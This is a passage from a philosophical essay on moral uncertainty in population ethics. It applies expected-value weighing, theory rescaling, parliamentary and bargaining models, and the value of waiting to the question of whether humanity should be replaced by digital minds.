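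A humanism that welcomes change cannot reject digital minds merely because they would be different. It could still object that nobody now alive would grow into them, or that a few companies would choose what they were like. If an upload is the same person who chose to be uploaded, both objections are weaker against freely chosen uploads than against successors that a laboratory designed on everyone else's behalf.

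## Choosing while unsure which population ethics is right

Someone might think there is an even chance that the argument that peaceful replacement wrongs nobody is right, but suspect that Frick is right about the value of humanity or that the total view is correct. If she acts on the argument and it is wrong, the result will be hard to undo, because nobody can have more children once the last generation is too old. If people keep having children, they can still decide to stop later.

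Someone unsure which population ethics is right could follow whichever theory she finds most likely. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, point out that if this theory has only a 10% chance of being true, she may choose an option that she is 90% sure is much worse than another. They examine a method that treats moral uncertainty the way people usually treat factual uncertainty.

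### Weighing theories by credence

To find an option's expected moral value, we multiply its value on each theory by our credence (degree of confidence) in that theory and add up the results. We then choose the option with the highest total. Greaves and Ord compare this to locking a bicycle, which makes sense even if theft is unlikely, because losing the bicycle would be far worse than having to turn a key.

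Suppose replacement would benefit living people by 1 unit in total. Someone has 50% credence in neutrality, on which nothing else is gained or lost, and 50% in a view on which ending humanity loses 100 units because humanity has final value. The expected value of replacement is 1 − 50 = −49, so she should oppose it. She should oppose it even with only 2% credence in the final-value view.

Now suppose she also gives 20% credence to the total view, on which a world of thriving digital minds would be 1,000 units better than one in which humans continue. She gives each of the other two views 40%.

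| View | Value of replacement, including the gain to the living | Credence without the total view | Credence with the total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | +1 | 50% | 40% |
| Final value of humanity | −99 | 50% | 40% |
| Total view | +1,001 | 0% | 20% |
| Expected value | | −49 | +161 |

The verdict reverses, even though she still thinks the total view is 80% likely to be false. If she keeps dividing the rest of her credence equally, any credence above about 5% in the total view is enough to favour replacement.

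Greaves and Ord explain that a theory on which all options are equally good has no influence on the choice, even for someone who is 99.9% sure of it. The person-affecting argument gives no reason in favour of replacement, so for anyone who has some doubt about it, the choice depends on other theories.

The reversal also assumes that the successors thrive. In the earlier example, humans would live at a welfare of 60 and digital minds at 90, so replacing humans with machines that feel nothing would lose twice as much welfare as replacing them with thriving minds would gain. If the gain is 1,000 units, the loss is 2,000. With credences of 40%, 40% and 20%, replacement has positive expected value only if the successors have more than about a 73% chance of thriving. This calculation leaves out the chance that they suffer.

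The loss of 100 units is uncertain too, since the successors might carry humanity on. Mogensen imagines a future without human organisms but with billions of emulated minds that have psychologies and virtual bodies much like ours. Many of us would value this very differently from ordinary extinction. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that such minds would preserve humanity's final value should reduce the expected loss on that view from 100 to 50. In the case without the total view, the expected value of replacement is then −24 instead of −49.

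Other credences can make a large digital population less attractive. Greaves and Ord show that someone with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with a critical level (Broome's single neutral level of welfare) should act as if she had 50% credence in a view with a critical level one-fifth as high. If the original level is 30, the combined level is 6. In the earlier example, 100 billion digital minds at 10 had more total welfare than 10 billion humans at 60. But subtracting 6 from each life's welfare leaves the minds with 400 billion units and the humans with 540 billion.

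Mogensen thinks that giving weight to several theories tends to make human survival look somewhat less valuable than it does on the total view alone. He knows of no plausible view on which inequality is good, but some views count it as bad. Serious proposals for a critical level put it at zero or above, at least among theories that value each life independently of the others. Giving these theories weight can therefore only lower the estimate, although he allows that some credence in the view that average welfare is what matters might offset the effect of a positive critical level. These points don't favour digital successors as such, because a digital population would lose value for the same reasons if its members were unequal or lived only slightly good lives.

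### Whether the theories share a scale

The numbers in the table all use the same unit, but the theories may not share one. Greaves and Ord illustrate the difficulty with a choice between 4 people whose average welfare is 50 and 16 people whose average is 25. The smaller population is better by 25 on the average view, and the larger is better by 200 on the total view. If we give the two views equal credence, the larger population seems to have the higher expected value. But nothing in the average view fixes the size of its unit. We could multiply all its values by a million without changing how it ranks outcomes, and the smaller population would then have the higher expected value.

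Some pairs of theories can be compared on a common measure. Presentists and defenders of the total view disagree about who else counts, but they agree about how good it is to improve a living person's life, so they can use that improvement as the unit. This does not work for the final value of humanity, which is not a kind of welfare. Someone could ask herself how much welfare she would want living people to give up to keep humanity going. Greaves and Ord discuss the possibility that each person must settle on such a rate, though no rule determines the right one. If so, the figure of 100 units for the loss comes from her own judgement and not from the theory.

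Another approach is to rescale the theories so that the values each assigns to the available options have the same variance. Mogensen describes a proposal of this kind by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). With only two options, no theory can then have more at stake than another, so the total view would no longer dominate. But this has an odd effect in the example, where the gain of 1 unit under neutrality would count as much as the loss of 99 under the final-value view. The choice would then depend only on credences, and replacement would win by 60% to 40%, partly because of a trivial benefit to living people.

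Some versions of neutrality do not fit the table. The usual repair to neutrality leaves some outcomes unranked. Greaves and Ord set aside theories that do this, and say they have very little idea how to handle the fully general case. The figure of +1 therefore represents a simple kind of neutrality that Broome's contradiction rules out.

### When the largest stakes decide

Even with a common scale, a theory on which the stakes are enormous can outweigh the rest. Greaves and Ord consider a choice between keeping a small benefit for living people and reducing the risk of extinction, supposing that humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 7 billion new people each century. Reducing the risk by 1 in 100,000 would then save 700 million lives on average. If this lowers each living person's lifetime welfare by 0.1%, the total loss is equivalent to 7 million lives. The case for the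 reduction on the total view is therefore about 99 times as strong as the case against it on a person-affecting theory. Anyone whose credence in the total view is more than about 1% of their credence in the person-affecting theory should therefore make the sacrifice.

Their model assumes that nobody comes after humanity. If digital minds come after us, the same reasoning can favour replacement. On the estimates that Greaves and MacAskill cite, a future with digital minds could contain 125 million lives for each person now alive. If those lives were as good as ours, someone who was almost certain that only living people matter, and had a credence of one in a million in the total view, would still have to give those future lives 125 times as much weight as everyone now alive.

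Greaves and Ord acknowledge that a result like this can be a reason to reject the method. A tiny credence that it is good to set cats on fire should not govern anyone's behaviour. They also discuss Bostrom's case of an unarmed mugger who promises any reward you like in return for your wallet. However unlikely he is to be telling the truth, he can promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet worthwhile in expectation.

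Greaves and Ord think that preventing extinction is more like buying insurance. People reasonably insure their homes although they will probably never claim, and an honest inquirer's credence in the total view should probably be at least 1%. They add that preventing extinction is not repugnant to recommend, since most people already think extinction would be very bad. That gives weaker support to replacing humanity, which many people do find repugnant. Greaves and Ord do not claim to have refuted those who reject the method because of swamping, and they apply it only to how good outcomes are. A person could accept their calculation and still hold that people's rights forbid some ways of achieving the best outcome.

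### A parliament of theories

In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) sketched an alternative he was developing with Ord. We imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and we act on the result. In Bostrom's example, a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism would live mostly for himself but might donate part of his income to research on existential risks. The utilitarian delegates would give up their influence on other issues to get their way on this one.

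*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) sets out rules for such a parliament. The delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide the vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has reason to compromise with a small minority. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so nobody has to act on an unlucky draw. Credence alone determines the number of delegates, so a theory gains no extra power from having enormous stakes.

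Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give the idea a mathematical form. Suppose that we have a credence of *p* in one theory and 1 − *p* in another, and that an option improves on failure to agree by *g* according to the first theory and *h* according to the second. The bargain selects the option for which

*g*^*p* × *h*^(1 − *p*)

is greatest. If there are only two options, and failure to agree is as bad as the worse option on each theory, the answer is to choose at random with odds that match the credences. Someone with equal credence in the total view and the final value of humanity would decide humanity's fate by tossing a coin.

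A third option can change this. If it achieves 70% of the maximum value on each theory, the bargain selects it whenever the credence in each theory is between 30% and 70%. Coexistence might be such an option, with a smaller but flourishing humanity and digital minds using most of the remaining resources. Suppose the stakes are 100 units on the final-value view and 1,000 on the total view, and each view has a credence of 50%. Full replacement has an expected value of 500 and coexistence 385, so someone who maximises expected value should still replace humanity. The bargain instead selects coexistence, however large the total view's stakes are, because multiplying one theory's values by a constant does not change which option has the greatest product.

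However, the verdict can depend on how we divide up the decision. If we ask separately whether births should continue and whether to build digital minds, each question has two options and we may toss a coin for each. If we ask both together, the delegates can trade, so that humans go on having children and digital minds come to exist. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this kind of inconsistency against bargaining, and tentatively judge bargaining inferior to at least one way of maximising expected value. Newberry and Ord describe a similar defect, in which a parliament with three theories and three options can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when it considers them in pairs.

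*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) explores a variant in which agents representing the theories receive shares of a person's resources, in proportion to the person's credence in each theory, and then bargain. Coexistence would suit this arrangement well, because on Frick's view a small but flourishing humanity could be enough, and such a humanity may not need a large share of the world's resources.

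### What waiting costs

If people keep having children for now, a later generation can still choose replacement. In the table's second case, acting now has an expected value of 161. Suppose instead that people could wait and find out which theory is true, and that the only loss from waiting would be the 1 unit for the living. They would then replace humanity only if the total view turned out to be right, and the expected value would be 20% of 1,000, or 200. If they learned nothing, they could still replace humanity later, with an expected value of 160. A 1 in 40 chance of settling the question would therefore make up for the lost unit. Mogensen notes that a person who weighs theories by credence may have reason to give something up for evidence about which is true, whereas someone already certain of a theory would not.

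Philosophers have argued about population ethics for decades without agreeing, so people may learn very little about which theory is true in another century. Greaves and Ord also warn that we cannot just wait until our uncertainty goes away, because doing nothing is itself a choice. People have a better hope of learning about the successors, including whether digital minds have experiences and how often their lives go badly. Those findings would matter on the total view, on the asymmetry and to anyone who cares what the successors inherit.

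How much is lost by delaying replacement depends on the theory. If humanity has final value, nothing is lost by continuing births. On the total view, delay postpones the successors' better lives. But if the future lasts a million years, a 100-year delay loses about one part in 10,000 of it, which is small next to the loss from building machines that feel nothing. Presentists may have more reason to hurry, since Bostrom's 2026 paper counts the people who die while they wait for better medicine, but those deaths are a reason to speed up medicine, not to end births sooner.

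Waiting looks worst to people who, like Benatar, think being born is a harm, and to those who accept the asymmetry and add up complaints, because they count every miserable child born in the meantime. Mogensen also quotes the philosopher Todd May, who argues that human extinction might be desirable because people inflict so much torment on other animals. On this view, every extra century of human life harms more animals, though people could reduce the number by treating animals better.

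Keeping open the option of continuing humanity need not require anyone to have a child they do not want. As long as enough people want children to sustain a population, everyone else can decline. People might also store embryos so that digital minds could bring humans back later, but the children would grow up without human parents, and someone who values humanity's unbroken history might not think this had restored it.

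Creating digital minds can be just as hard to undo. Once conscious successors exist, they have interests, and shutting them down might count as killing them, so coexistence also removes an option. People who want to keep every choice open would have to keep having children and avoid creating large numbers of digital minds, at least until they know more about what those minds' lives would be like.

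If each generation postpones the decision to replace humanity because the next will know more, people in effect choose that humans continue, even if the total view is true and the successors would thrive. The argument for waiting is strongest while people are still learning, and weakens if a century of research leaves them as unsure as before. Even then, a generation that saw no good reason to end births would not need a theory of population ethics to justify having children.
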